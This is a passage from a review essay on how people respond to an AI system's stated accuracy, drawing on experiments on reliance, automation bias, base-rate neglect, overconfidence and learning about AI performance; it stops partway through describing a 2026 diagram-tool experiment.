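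Using a system's stated accuracy as μ is an application of the model that the paper did not test. The result also depends on which figure is used. When 1% of claims are fraudulent, the fraud detector's flags are right only 8% of the time. The model also has a lower threshold, 12% when λ is 0.5, below which a person rejects everything without looking. At that λ, an officer who takes 90% as the chance that a flag is right accepts every flag unread, while an officer who knows the positive predictive value is 8% dismisses every flag unread. At a λ of 0.25, both would look.

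Agarwal and colleagues found that people tried less hard after seeing a confident prediction, which gives the model some support. Conlisk's objection also applies, because the model assumes that working out the best way to divide one's attention takes no attention itself.

### What machine advice does to a person with limited attention

*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) applies rational inattention to machine advice. In its main model, the machine gives accurate but incomplete information, which the person can take in without using any attention. A negative reading rules out the condition, while a positive one makes it more likely but leaves the person to judge the rest of the evidence.

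A doctor with a λ of 0.5 might be screening patients of whom 10% have a disease. Without a machine, 10% is below the lower threshold, so the doctor clears everyone without reading the files. The doctor is right about 90% of patients but misses every case. If a machine then reads the scans and rules out 80% of the patients with certainty, half of the remaining patients have the disease. Their files are now worth reading, and the doctor judges 88% of these patients correctly. Overall accuracy rises to 97.6%, but the doctor now has to read files and raises false alarms for 1.2% of all patients, having done neither before.

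Boyacı and colleagues prove that all three effects hold more generally. The machine's input never lowers overall accuracy. It can increase false positives even while it reduces missed cases. It can also make people work harder, and this happens when they have the least attention to spare, for instance under time pressure or while multitasking. The example suggests that this is because an overloaded person who had given up on reading files finds some worth reading again.

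The accuracy result depends on the machine's information being accurate and on the person giving it the right weight.

### Acceptance as a lapse

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Complacency* is the related tendency to monitor an automated system less than its reliability warrants.

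Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They found complacency mainly when people had several tasks competing for their attention. Both problems occurred in experts as well as novices. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. They concluded that the two problems overlap and that attention is central to both.

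On this account, people accept a wrong output because their attention was elsewhere, not because they weighed a check and decided against it. They might well have wanted to check if someone had asked them. The best evidence for such lapses comes from cases where people look at information that contradicts the system and still follow the system. They have already made the effort to look, so wanting to save that effort can't fully explain their acceptance. A defender of rational inattention could reply that taking in a reading requires much more effort than glancing at it.

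Missed errors alone aren't enough to distinguish complacency from a rational choice to limit attention, because someone who allocates attention optimally also misses errors. To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that people checked less than was justified by their own stakes and the time and effort checking takes, and few studies measure that time and effort. It is somewhat better evidence of complacency if people behave the same way after being told to be careful. But this instruction changes neither the benefit of a check nor the effort it takes, so someone choosing rationally might ignore it too.

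### Why experience may not reveal which is better

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, prove that people can fail to discover a system's true quality by using it, even if they care about every decision and update their beliefs each time they see a result. In their example, a physician decides on biopsies with a machine's help and learns the truth only after doing a biopsy. If neither the physician's judgment nor the machine's leads to one, nobody finds out whether the machine was right, and the physician's opinion of it stays the same. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this *verification bias*.

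Suppose the physician has 80% sensitivity and specificity. The supplier states 90% for both for the machine, but the physician suspects that both are only 70% on these patients. Each positive reading that proves to be cancer then multiplies the odds that the 90% figures are correct, rather than the 70% ones, by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm divides those odds by 3, so one false alarm outweighs four confirmed cancers.

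Suppose the machine is the better kind, the physician follows it, and 20 patients in 100 have cancer. The physician sees 18 confirmed cancers and 8 false alarms. That record is good, but the false alarms count for more than the confirmed cancers, so the physician's confidence falls. Eventually the physician goes back to relying on their own judgment and does a biopsy whenever their own reading is positive. Each biopsy shows whether the machine was right, including when its reading was negative. Confidence in the machine recovers, the physician starts following it again, and the cycle repeats forever.

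The opposite failure occurs when the condition is common. If the machine is the worse kind and 80 of 100 patients have cancer, a physician who follows it sees 56 confirmed cancers and 6 false alarms. The physician never sees the 24 cancers it missed, because those patients get no biopsy. The physician therefore grows more confident in the machine and may settle on it permanently, even though it is the worse option.

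According to the formulas in de Véricourt and Gurkan's proofs, a physician facing these accuracy rates wavers endlessly over a better machine when up to about 33% of patients have the disease. Above about 65%, the physician can make a lasting mistake about a worse machine. Between those values, the physician ends up with the right answer whether the machine is better or worse.

This result is mathematical, so it shows only what could happen to physicians. It also assumes that they learn nothing from patients who have no biopsy, not even from how often the machine clears people. Still, it weakens the common inference that people who keep overruling a good system have an underlying mistrust of machines, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) explains. Gurkan's recommended remedy there is to learn from the machine constantly instead of selectively.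 In the benefits office, that would mean investigating some unflagged claims as well as flagged ones.

### Telling the accounts apart

The table compares what the accounts predict. Simon, Parasuraman and Manzey did not discuss stated accuracy in these terms, so some entries extend their ideas. Workload does little to distinguish the accounts, because three of them predict that busier people accept more. Stakes are a better test, because if people check more when more depends on the answer, acceptance is at least partly a choice.

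| What changes | Satisficing | Rational inattention | Automation bias and complacency | Verification bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | More checking only if the person's standard rises | More checking | Little change | Changes which cases people act on, and so what they see |
| Heavier workload | Lower standard, more acceptance | More acceptance | More acceptance | No direct prediction |
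| Higher stated accuracy | Acceptance jumps once the figure meets the standard | Checking declines, then stops at the threshold | Little change until experience bears it out | More initial trust, which may not last |
| More feedback on errors | The standard shifts with experience | Checking changes if the believed error rate does | Attention recovers for a time | Beliefs improve if feedback includes cases nobody acted on |

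## Experiments that change the stated accuracy

A system with a higher stated accuracy usually gives better outputs too, so researchers can't tell from ordinary use whether people are responding to the stated accuracy or to the outputs. In an experiment, they can give everyone the same outputs and change only the stated accuracy. If people then follow the system more often when told it is 90% accurate than when told it is 60% accurate, the stated accuracy must be the reason.

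### The speed-dating experiments

Yin and colleagues ran three experiments like this. The first had 1,994 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read descriptions of forty people who had been to real speed-dating events, including what each person valued in a partner and how they had rated their date. For each person, the participant predicted whether they wanted to see the date again, then saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could change the answer.

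One group received no information about the model's accuracy. Each of the other groups read that it had been correct on 60, 70, 90 or 95% of a large set of earlier cases, and saw the figure again with every prediction. All four figures were true, because Yin and colleagues had built four models with those scores on 500 test cases. The four models made the same predictions about the forty people in the experiment.

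Participants followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was high. Group averages were between 73% and 89% for the agreement fraction and between 20% and 60% for the switch fraction. The effect was clear, but stated accuracy explained only 3.6% of the variation between participants in the agreement fraction and 6.1% in the switch fraction.

People who saw a stated accuracy of 90 or 95% followed the model more often than people who saw 60%, 70% or no figure, with few clear differences within either set. Satisficing would produce a jump like this if many people set their threshold for a good enough source between 70 and 90%. But 70 to 90% is also the widest gap between the figures tested, so the results could look much the same if people followed the model steadily more often as its stated accuracy rose.

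### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

After twenty predictions, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was 80% in every group. In the remaining twenty predictions, the stated accuracy still had an effect, but it now explained only 0.7% of the variation in agreement fractions and 1.4% in switch fractions. These percentages make the drop look larger than it was because they depend on squared differences. The gaps between the group averages shrank by a little more than half relative to the variation among participants.

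Every group agreed with the model more after the feedback, including people who had read that it was 95% accurate and had just learned that it scored 80%. Yin and colleagues think people were comparing the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model. The most useful evidence comes from people who were told the model was 60% accurate and scored between 60 and 80% themselves. If they had been comparing their own scores with that stated figure, they should have followed the model less, but their switch fraction rose by 11 to 15 percentage points. This exploratory analysis covered about 150 people, so it is suggestive at best.

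Nearly everyone did better by following the model more often, so people gave fewer correct answers when the stated accuracy was low. An inflated figure would have done harm only if the model had been less accurate than they were.

The further a score on twenty predictions falls below the stated accuracy, the more reason there is to doubt the stated figure. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 16 or fewer out of 20 about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is only a weak reason to doubt a stated accuracy of 90%. The same model would get 11 or fewer in less than one in 10,000 sets of twenty, so someone who sees a score of 55% can be almost certain that the 90% figure doesn't hold for the cases at hand.

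In the second experiment, 757 people saw a stated accuracy of 60% or 90%, and then a feedback screen that gave the model's score as 55% or 100%. After a score of 55%, the stated figure no longer had a detectable effect, which is a sensible response to the 90% claim. After a score of 100%, people who had seen the 90% figure still followed the model more often than those who had seen 60%. This is harder to justify, because a model that is right 60% of the time would get twenty out of twenty only about once in 27,000 attempts.

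Poor results therefore seem to reduce the effect of a high stated accuracy more than good results reduce the effect of a low one. The second experiment can't establish this alone, since the two scores came from different sets of speed daters. The third experiment, with 1,042 people, also complicates this finding, because the stated accuracy still mattered after a score of 55% when the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%. The model's score had a strong effect on switching at both stated figures, even though everyone saw identical predictions in the second half.

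The format of the record may also matter. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes an experiment in which people became less inclined to prefer an algorithm's advice when they saw its past performance as a series of numbers instead of an average. It reports that the researchers attributed this to the extra mental effort. A series also makes the algorithm's poor results visible, which could have the same effect.

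### Adding a confidence score

In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to every prediction. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, and the model got 55% or 95% of the first twenty predictions right. The confidence scores were either all between 0.5 and 0.8 or all between 0.8 and 1. Participants also estimated the chance that each prediction was right.

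Before the feedback, raising the stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased the switch fraction by 5.5 percentage points and the agreement fraction by 2.9 points among people with the weaker model. The table gives the effects after the feedback as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical variation among individuals. Researchers often call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

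| Change | Belief that predictions are right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy 60% to 90% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy 55% to 95% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on switching. If switch fractions varied as much among participants as they had before the feedback, its standardized effect of 0.75 equals a difference of about 24 percentage points, compared with about 6 for stated accuracy. The comparison slightly favors observed accuracy because it changed by 40 points, while stated accuracy changed by 30.

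The stated figure's effect on switching, 0.19 on average, also depended heavily on how the model had scored. Rechkemmer and Yin report that the effect was 0.41 larger when the model had scored 95% than when it had scored 55%. That works out at roughly 0.4 after the good score and zero after the bad one, the same pattern as in the second experiment by Yin and colleagues. One possible reason is that participants working alone were right only 54% of the time in the first half, so they had almost nothing to gain from following a model that scored 55%, whatever its stated accuracy.

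High confidence scores made people believe the predictions more but did not reliably make them follow the predictions more often. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may treat measured accuracy as a fact and confidence as the model's own guess. They also suggest that people switch to the model's prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold, so a modest rise in belief often doesn't change their decision. The wording of the question may also have inflated the effect on belief. Participants saw a number between 0 and 1 and then had to give a number in the same range, which makes it easy to stay close to the first one.

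Each participant saw either only high confidence scores or only low ones, so the experiment compared two groups of people. It didn't test how one person treats outputs with different scores, and its results therefore don't mean that people ignore the scores when choosing which outputs to follow.

### Advisers with a hidden or disclosed rate

In the first speed-dating experiment, the model did better than nearly all of the participants. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested advisers that could be much worse than the people using them. Their 545 participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth.

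A system based on the language model GPT-4 had picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. Bhattacharya and colleagues chose sets of five transcripts on which it had been right once, twice or three times, to create advisers with accuracy rates of 20, 40 and 60%. Participants made their own guess about each transcript, then saw the AI's guess and could switch to it. Half of them also learned the adviser's accuracy rate. This rate was calculated from the same transcripts they were judging, so the usual doubt about whether test cases resemble the cases in use did not apply.

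| Adviser's accuracy | Switches, rate hidden | Switches, rate disclosed | Change in accuracy, rate hidden | Change in accuracy, rate disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | about 0 |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | +10 points | +10 points |

The switch rates here are shares of all transcripts, including those where the participant and the AI agreed from the start, so they can't be compared with the switch fractions above. The last two columns compare people's final answers with their first guesses. Only the loss of 5 points and the two gains of 10 points are statistically significant.

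When the accuracy rate was hidden, people relied on all three advisers about equally. They had little other information to judge the advisers by, since nobody told them which guesses were right. Showing the rate made people switch to the two weaker advisers less often but made almost no difference with the best one.

Prior expectations can explain both results. Participants who didn't know the rate expected the AI to be right on about 60% of transcripts, whichever adviser they had. The disclosed rate matched this expectation for people with the 60% adviser. It was lower than expected for the others, who then switched to the AI's answer less often. Bhattacharya and colleagues express this as a rule in which people compare their own chance of being right with the AI's, using their expectation when they don't know the true rate. Consistent with this rule, people in the groups without a disclosed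 rate switched more often if they expected more from the AI. People also switched more when they found a transcript difficult and less when they were confident in their own guess.

Most participants said how accurate they expected the AI to be at the end, when their earlier decisions might have influenced their answer. Smaller groups who answered before seeing any of the AI's guesses, with a $1.50 reward for a correct estimate, also expected about 60%. Answering beforehand changed how people then used the weakest adviser, which suggests that some people don't think about a system's accuracy unless asked.

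The same explanation fits the first speed-dating experiment, where people who saw no figure behaved much like people who saw 60 or 70%. If they already assumed an accuracy in that range, only a figure of 90% or more would have been new information. In the game-show experiment, no adviser did better than people expected, so that experiment can't show whether people rely more on an adviser when they learn it is better than they expected.

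The evidence that disclosure protected people from the weakest adviser is less solid than it appears in the table. Final accuracy was 26% with the rate hidden and 25% with it disclosed. The informed group avoided a loss only when compared with its own first guesses, which were about 6 points less accurate than the other group's. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute that gap to chance, and they may well be right, but the drop in switching is a firmer result. The evidence of a benefit is better for the 40% adviser, where final accuracy was 44% with disclosure and 38% without.

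Some people also kept using an adviser that was worse than guessing. With three contestants, a random guess is right a third of the time, but this adviser was right only 20% of the time. Its choice was a reason to pick someone else, since the other two contestants had a 40% chance each on average. People who knew its accuracy still switched to its answer on 14% of transcripts.

### Experiments with language models

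Recent experiments on language models have mostly tested information other than stated accuracy. According to the literature review in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), early research on reliance studied accuracy information and explanations, while research on language models studies explanations and expressions of uncertainty.

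In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to varying a stated figure. In June 2025, they showed 5,151 American adults who regularly use AI a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw a wrong one. One version showed "85%" or "30%" confidence under the answer, and others expressed high or low confidence in words.

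People who saw a high confidence label (85%) rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and people who saw a low one (30%) rated it at 3.62. This difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. The labels had weaker effects on medical answers than on other answers, although people in a separate survey said that knowing an AI's uncertainty mattered most for topics such as health.

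Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Whether it was right explained almost half of the variation in how much they trusted the chatbot afterwards, and the type of label no longer made a detectable difference. As in the speed-dating experiment, the stated figure seems to have had a weak effect and the results a much stronger one. But Warren and colleagues tested a confidence score for one answer rather than an accuracy rate for the chatbot, and they measured opinions rather than decisions. We can only guess from studies of older systems whether telling people "this chatbot is right 90% of the time" changes what they do with its answers.

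Experiments that measure decisions show why a stated accuracy might have limited value. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials. The experimental conditions changed how often people followed the advice but did not make them better at spotting errors in it. Participants overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the incorrect advice. Their final decisions were right in about 64% of trials, so they would have done better by always following the AI.

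In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People relied less on the wrong answers when sources were provided or when an explanation contradicted itself. An overall accuracy rate is the same for every output, so it would probably also affect reliance on right and wrong outputs alike. Information that differs between outputs has a better chance of helping people choose which ones to rely on.

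### Stakes and checking

The break-even rule and rational inattention both predict that people will check more when an error costs more. Yin and colleagues tested a version of this by paying half of the participants in their first experiment 10 cents for each correct answer, up to $4, on top of a flat $1.50. The bonus had no significant effect on how often people followed the model, before or after the feedback, and it didn't change their response to the stated accuracy. With about 1,000 people in each half, the experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one eighth of a standard deviation, so any effect of the bonus was probably small.

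However, this is weak evidence against the theories. The bonus rewarded correct answers, so a person who thought harder might follow the model more on some cases and less on others, without changing how often they followed it overall. Participants could also check the model only against the profile they had already read.

Newer experiments did find an effect of paying people for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could answer questions or decline to, with or without access to a language model that was usually wrong. Access to the AI nearly eliminated their willingness to decline. Paying them for accuracy made them ask for and follow the AI's advice less often and answer more accurately. It also made them slightly more willing to decline, though still far less willing than people without the AI.

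The two results are compatible. Higher stakes may make people more careful, and whether they then rely on the system more or less would depend on how good it is. In the first speed-dating experiment, the model was better than almost every participant, so careful thought gave people little reason to follow it less. But careful people have good reason to avoid advice that is usually wrong.

The stakes in all these experiments are tiny compared with those a benefits officer or a doctor faces. Rechkemmer and Yin paid participants $1 if one randomly chosen prediction out of forty was correct, so a correct prediction was worth 2.5 cents on average. Participants typically spent 17 minutes on the whole experiment, or about 25 seconds per prediction. Yin and colleagues warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions may behave differently from online workers predicting the outcome of a date.

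The experiments also reveal little about how people check a system's outputs or its stated accuracy. Participants in the speed-dating and game-show tasks could not find out whether an output was right before deciding, so the researchers could record only whether they followed it. Participants also did not have to check the stated accuracy themselves, because the feedback screen counted the model's correct predictions. The strong effect of observed accuracy is therefore an effect of receiving a reliable score, and people who have to work out that score themselves may never do so.

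Some researchers have begun to study directly how people check facts when they use AI. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examines how a chatbot's warmth affects how much people rely on it when they search for information. It cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and others in which people with access to an AI checked facts less often when answering medical questions, and did worse.

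## Experiments on whether people understand the figure

People in the speed-dating and game-show experiments responded to a stated accuracy, but they only needed to know that 90% is better than 60%. Other experiments are more demanding because participants have to work out the chance that a positive result is right, price a bet on the system, or predict whether it will succeed at a particular task.

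### Inferring the chance that a positive result is right

Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys ran the best-known experiment (*Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, 1978). They told 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals that a disease affects one person in 1,000 and that the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. They then asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. The answer is about 2%, because testing 1,000 people would produce about 50 false positives and at most one true positive. Only 11 of the 60 gave that answer. The most common answer, from 27 of them, was 95%.

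The answer of 95% is 100% minus the test's 5% false-positive rate. This is the test's specificity, which these respondents mistook for its positive predictive value. Psychologists call this error *base-rate neglect* because it ignores how rare the disease is. The question didn't give the test's sensitivity, but a sensitivity below 100% would only push the correct answer further below 2%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, blamed much of the difficulty on percentages. In one of their problems, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of women with cancer have a positive mammogram, and so do 9.6% of women without it. *Natural frequencies* express the same facts as counts of one group of people as it divides into smaller groups. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those test positive, as do 95 of the 990 without cancer. The chance of cancer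 after a positive result is then 8 out of 103, or about 8%. The percentages for positive results are each taken from a different group, so the reader has to factor in the base rate, which the counts already include.

*Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) later pooled 226 performance estimates from 35 articles. Natural frequencies still helped, although people did worse in both formats than in the original experiment.

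| Share of correct answers | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | 16% | 46% |
| McDowell and Jacobs | 4% | 24% |

In the pooled data, natural frequencies make the right answer about six times as common, but three quarters of people still get it wrong. Pictures and shorter versions of the problem helped with both formats. This suggests that part of the benefit of natural frequencies comes from seeing which group is part of which, rather than from the use of counts.

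A supplier could describe the fraud detector this way, as counts of flagged claims out of 10,000. Such a description is true for only one base rate, so each office would need its own version. The experiments also gave people every number they needed, but a stated accuracy alone does not provide them.

### What people will pay for a bet on a system

Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) had 91 people choose between gambles on systems with different stated accuracies, and asked 20 people to name the amount of cash they considered equal in value to such a gamble. If a bet pays 100 when a 90% accurate system is right, someone who went by the average payout would value it at 90.

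People's choices departed from this in a regular way, which Kamada and colleagues describe with a *probability weighting function*. For a stated accuracy *p*, the weight that *p* carries in the decision is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.751$$

If γ were 1, the weight would equal the stated accuracy. A value below 1 raises small probabilities and lowers large ones.

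| Stated accuracy | Weight in the decision |
|---|---|
| 10% | 16% |
| 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 99% | 96% |

Improvements in accuracy close to 100% affect people's decisions more than their size would suggest. A 9-point increase from 90% to 99% adds about 15 points to the weight people give the figure, while a 30-point increase from 60% to 90% adds only 27. People also overweight the errors of very accurate systems. A person who weights 99% as 96% chooses as if the system failed four times as often as it does. In the earlier example, where checking breaks even at an error rate of 2.5%, that person would check every output of a 99% accurate system, even though its error rate is too low to make checking worthwhile.

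These weights describe people's choices, which may not match their beliefs about the system's accuracy. Someone may accept that a system is right 90% of the time and still prefer a sure 85 to the gamble because they dislike risk. Someone else may make the same choice because they suspect that the supplier has exaggerated the figure. Twenty people is also a small sample for cash values, and a single γ for a group can hide large differences among its members.

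Wording is a further complication, because "correct 80%" and "incorrect 20%" describe the same system. If people applied the formula to whichever number they read, they would give a 20% error rate a weight of 25%, leaving 75% for success, slightly more than the 71% they would give a stated accuracy of 80%. The weighting alone would therefore slightly favor the negative wording, but research on consumers suggests the opposite. Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information Before and After Consuming the Product*, found that people rated ground beef more highly when it was labeled "75% lean" than when it was labeled "25% fat". The difference shrank once people had tasted the beef, much as the stated accuracy mattered less in the speed-dating experiments once people had seen the model's score.

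### Explaining what 75% means

If people respond weakly to a stated accuracy because a percentage means little to them, then explaining the percentage should strengthen their response. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this on loan applications. Participants read an applicant's details, such as income and credit history, and decided whether to grant the loan. They then saw a system's recommendation and could change their answer.

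Of the 281 participants, 87 saw only the recommendation. Another 92 also read that the system was 75% accurate. The remaining 102 read the same figure with an analogy that likened the system's accuracy to that of a five-day weather forecast, the reliability of the AstraZeneca covid vaccine, or the punctuality of French trains.

Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the system. People got 54% of the loans right without the figure, 55% with it, and 48% when it came with an analogy, a statistically significant drop. The system was right on seven of the ten loans, so all three groups would have done better by following it every time.

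As in the game-show experiment, the 75% figure may have had no effect because it was close to what people already assumed. The loan experiment was also only large enough to detect moderate or larger effects, so it could have missed a small one.

There is little evidence that the analogies made the figure clearer. Among people who saw an analogy, those who knew its subject (the weather forecast, vaccine or trains) well rated the system as easier to understand (3.3 to 3.4 out of 5) than those who didn't (2.9 to 3.0). But the analogy group as a whole gave no higher ratings than the other groups. He and colleagues acknowledge that they had no objective measure of understanding, such as asking people to predict how many of the ten recommendations would be right.

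Some participants' comments suggest how an analogy can backfire. One said that weather forecasts were usually wrong, and so trusted the system less. Of the 57 people who disliked their analogy, 14 said the percentage was already clear enough. In an older experiment on health risks by Barilli and colleagues, people who saw no analogy rated a 1 in 100 risk at 3.5 on a seven-point scale and a 1 in 900 risk at 3.1. Adding an analogy lowered both ratings by one point and did not make the two risks easier to tell apart.

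In a second loan experiment, 248 people each used all three analogies. They knew far less about French trains than about weather forecasts (1.7 against 5.1 on a six-point scale), yet they relied on the system equally with both analogies. This is decent evidence that the choice of analogy made little difference. The experiment can't show whether analogies help at all, since every participant saw them.

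### Whether people overrate their own ability

He et al. conclude that people understood the figure well enough but ignored it because they thought they could do better than 75% themselves. Participants could have been overestimating themselves in this way, since 20 people who judged the loans without advice in a pilot study got only 43% right. But the explanation is a guess, because the main experiment did not measure how well participants thought they were doing.

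Overconfidence also explains only about half of the mistakes. It should lead people to reject good recommendations, yet 51% of the wrong answers came from accepting bad ones. By the paper's figures, participants agreed with the system at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They would have scored higher by following it more often, but they also couldn't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

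He and Gadiraju, with Lucie Kuiper, measured self-assessment directly in another experiment that year. In *Knowing About Knowing*, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with advice from an AI that was right on four of every six questions. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. People who overestimated their score had switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% among people who estimated correctly.

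This is weaker support than it looks, because the comparison partly guarantees its own result. Participants estimated their final scores after using the advice. If two people both estimate that they got four right, but one followed the AI and got four while the other ignored it and got two, only the second counts as overestimating. Ignoring good advice lowers a person's score, which makes any given estimate look more inflated. Low reliance could therefore cause overestimation, rather than the other way round.

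The experiment also included a better test of whether people ignore advice mainly because they overrate themselves. About half of the participants went through a four-question tutorial that gave them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 87 people in this group whose first estimates were wrong, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. If overrating were the main reason, the former overestimators should then have followed the advice more. Their switch fraction rose from 31% to 36% and their agreement fraction fell from 60% to 57%, but neither change was significant. Among people who had underestimated themselves, the share of correct answers fell from 73% to 55%. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway, because people who score better than they expected have often been lucky and are unlikely to be as lucky on the next six questions.

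Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, avoid the circularity by measuring confidence on cases without AI. Their 732 participants looked at 160 photographs and stated the probability that the person in each one was over 21. In half the rounds, 493 participants also saw an AI's probability. Caplin and colleagues told these participants the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, and that its probabilities were calibrated.

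Working alone, 79.5% of people were overconfident, and on average their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points. The AI did better than about 94% of them. Seeing the AI's probabilities raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points from 65.5%, but 68% of those who saw them still did worse than the AI alone.

People who judged their own ability accurately gained more. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 1.4 points, about a fifth of the average benefit. Consistent with this, more confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people lost more where it was wrong.

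This is better evidence that overrating oneself makes people waste good advice, though the effect is modest and the study did not assign people to be overconfident. The gap in accuracy between the 25th and 75th percentiles of participants was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 points with it. Caplin and colleagues also estimate that the gap with AI would fall to 2.3 points if everyone knew their own ability exactly, assuming that the link between calibration and benefit is causal.

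Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found the same pattern among 27 students solving visual puzzles. When their answer differed from the AI's, students with the lowest confidence in their own answer adopted the AI's 82% of the time, and those with the highest confidence did so 36% of the time. The screen gave the AI's past accuracy as 76%. That figure was a rough summary of two systems, one right on 88% of its test puzzles and the other on 63%, so a student who believed it would have underestimated the first system and overestimated the second.

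People therefore seem to under-rely on systems partly because they overrate their own ability. This doesn't explain why they accept wrong outputs, and the tutorial provided no evidence that correcting their self-assessment makes them follow a system more.

### From an overall rate to one task

A person who accepts a system's overall accuracy rate still has to decide what it implies for the task at hand. One shortcut is to consider how hard the task would be for a person, which Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call *human projection*. People who do this expect a machine to do better on tasks that humans find easy. They also treat a failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability, because a capable person would rarely make that mistake, and a success on a hard task as a sign of high ability.

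Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%. That model is long outdated, but it suits the experiment because its errors were unrelated to how hard people found the problems, so the best prediction of its performance was the same for every problem.

Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people, but their expectations fell only about half as steeply as they did for another person. Participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on a different problem. A failure lowered their expectations more if that problem was easy, and a success raised them more if it was hard.

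Dreyfuss and Raux then let 117 people learn from experience. The participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. Color labels marked the two kinds of problem.

| | Success rate of people | Success rate of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems hard for people | 23% | 66% |
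| Average | 50.5% | 66% |

The AI has a higher overall success rate than people, but people do better on the easy problems. With ten easy and ten hard problems, giving the AI all of them yields about 13.2 successes, while giving it only the hard ones yields 14.4. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything and 55% used it for only the hard problems, the best choice. When it was presented as an impersonal "black box", those figures were 15% and 73%. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

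They also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. About 900 current and expectant parents saw real conversations in which it had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more reasonable mistakes than others. For example, advice on where to install a car seat is a more understandable reply to "Which car seat should I buy?" than advice on baby food. Parents who saw unreasonable errors lowered their opinion of Dewey's performance 80% more than parents who saw reasonable ones. When offered a link to the chatbot and a link to articles, 39% of the parents who saw unreasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or roughly 6 and 15 people.

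Dewey's answers were mostly good, so Dreyfuss and Raux regard the parents' reaction as a mistake. That seems a bit harsh, because the parents had seen only a few failures, and a bizarre failure might well indicate a worse system in general.

A newer experiment doesn't find the same effect on decisions. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written request. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants saw a summary of its error rate, then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, where a success would pay 50 cents.

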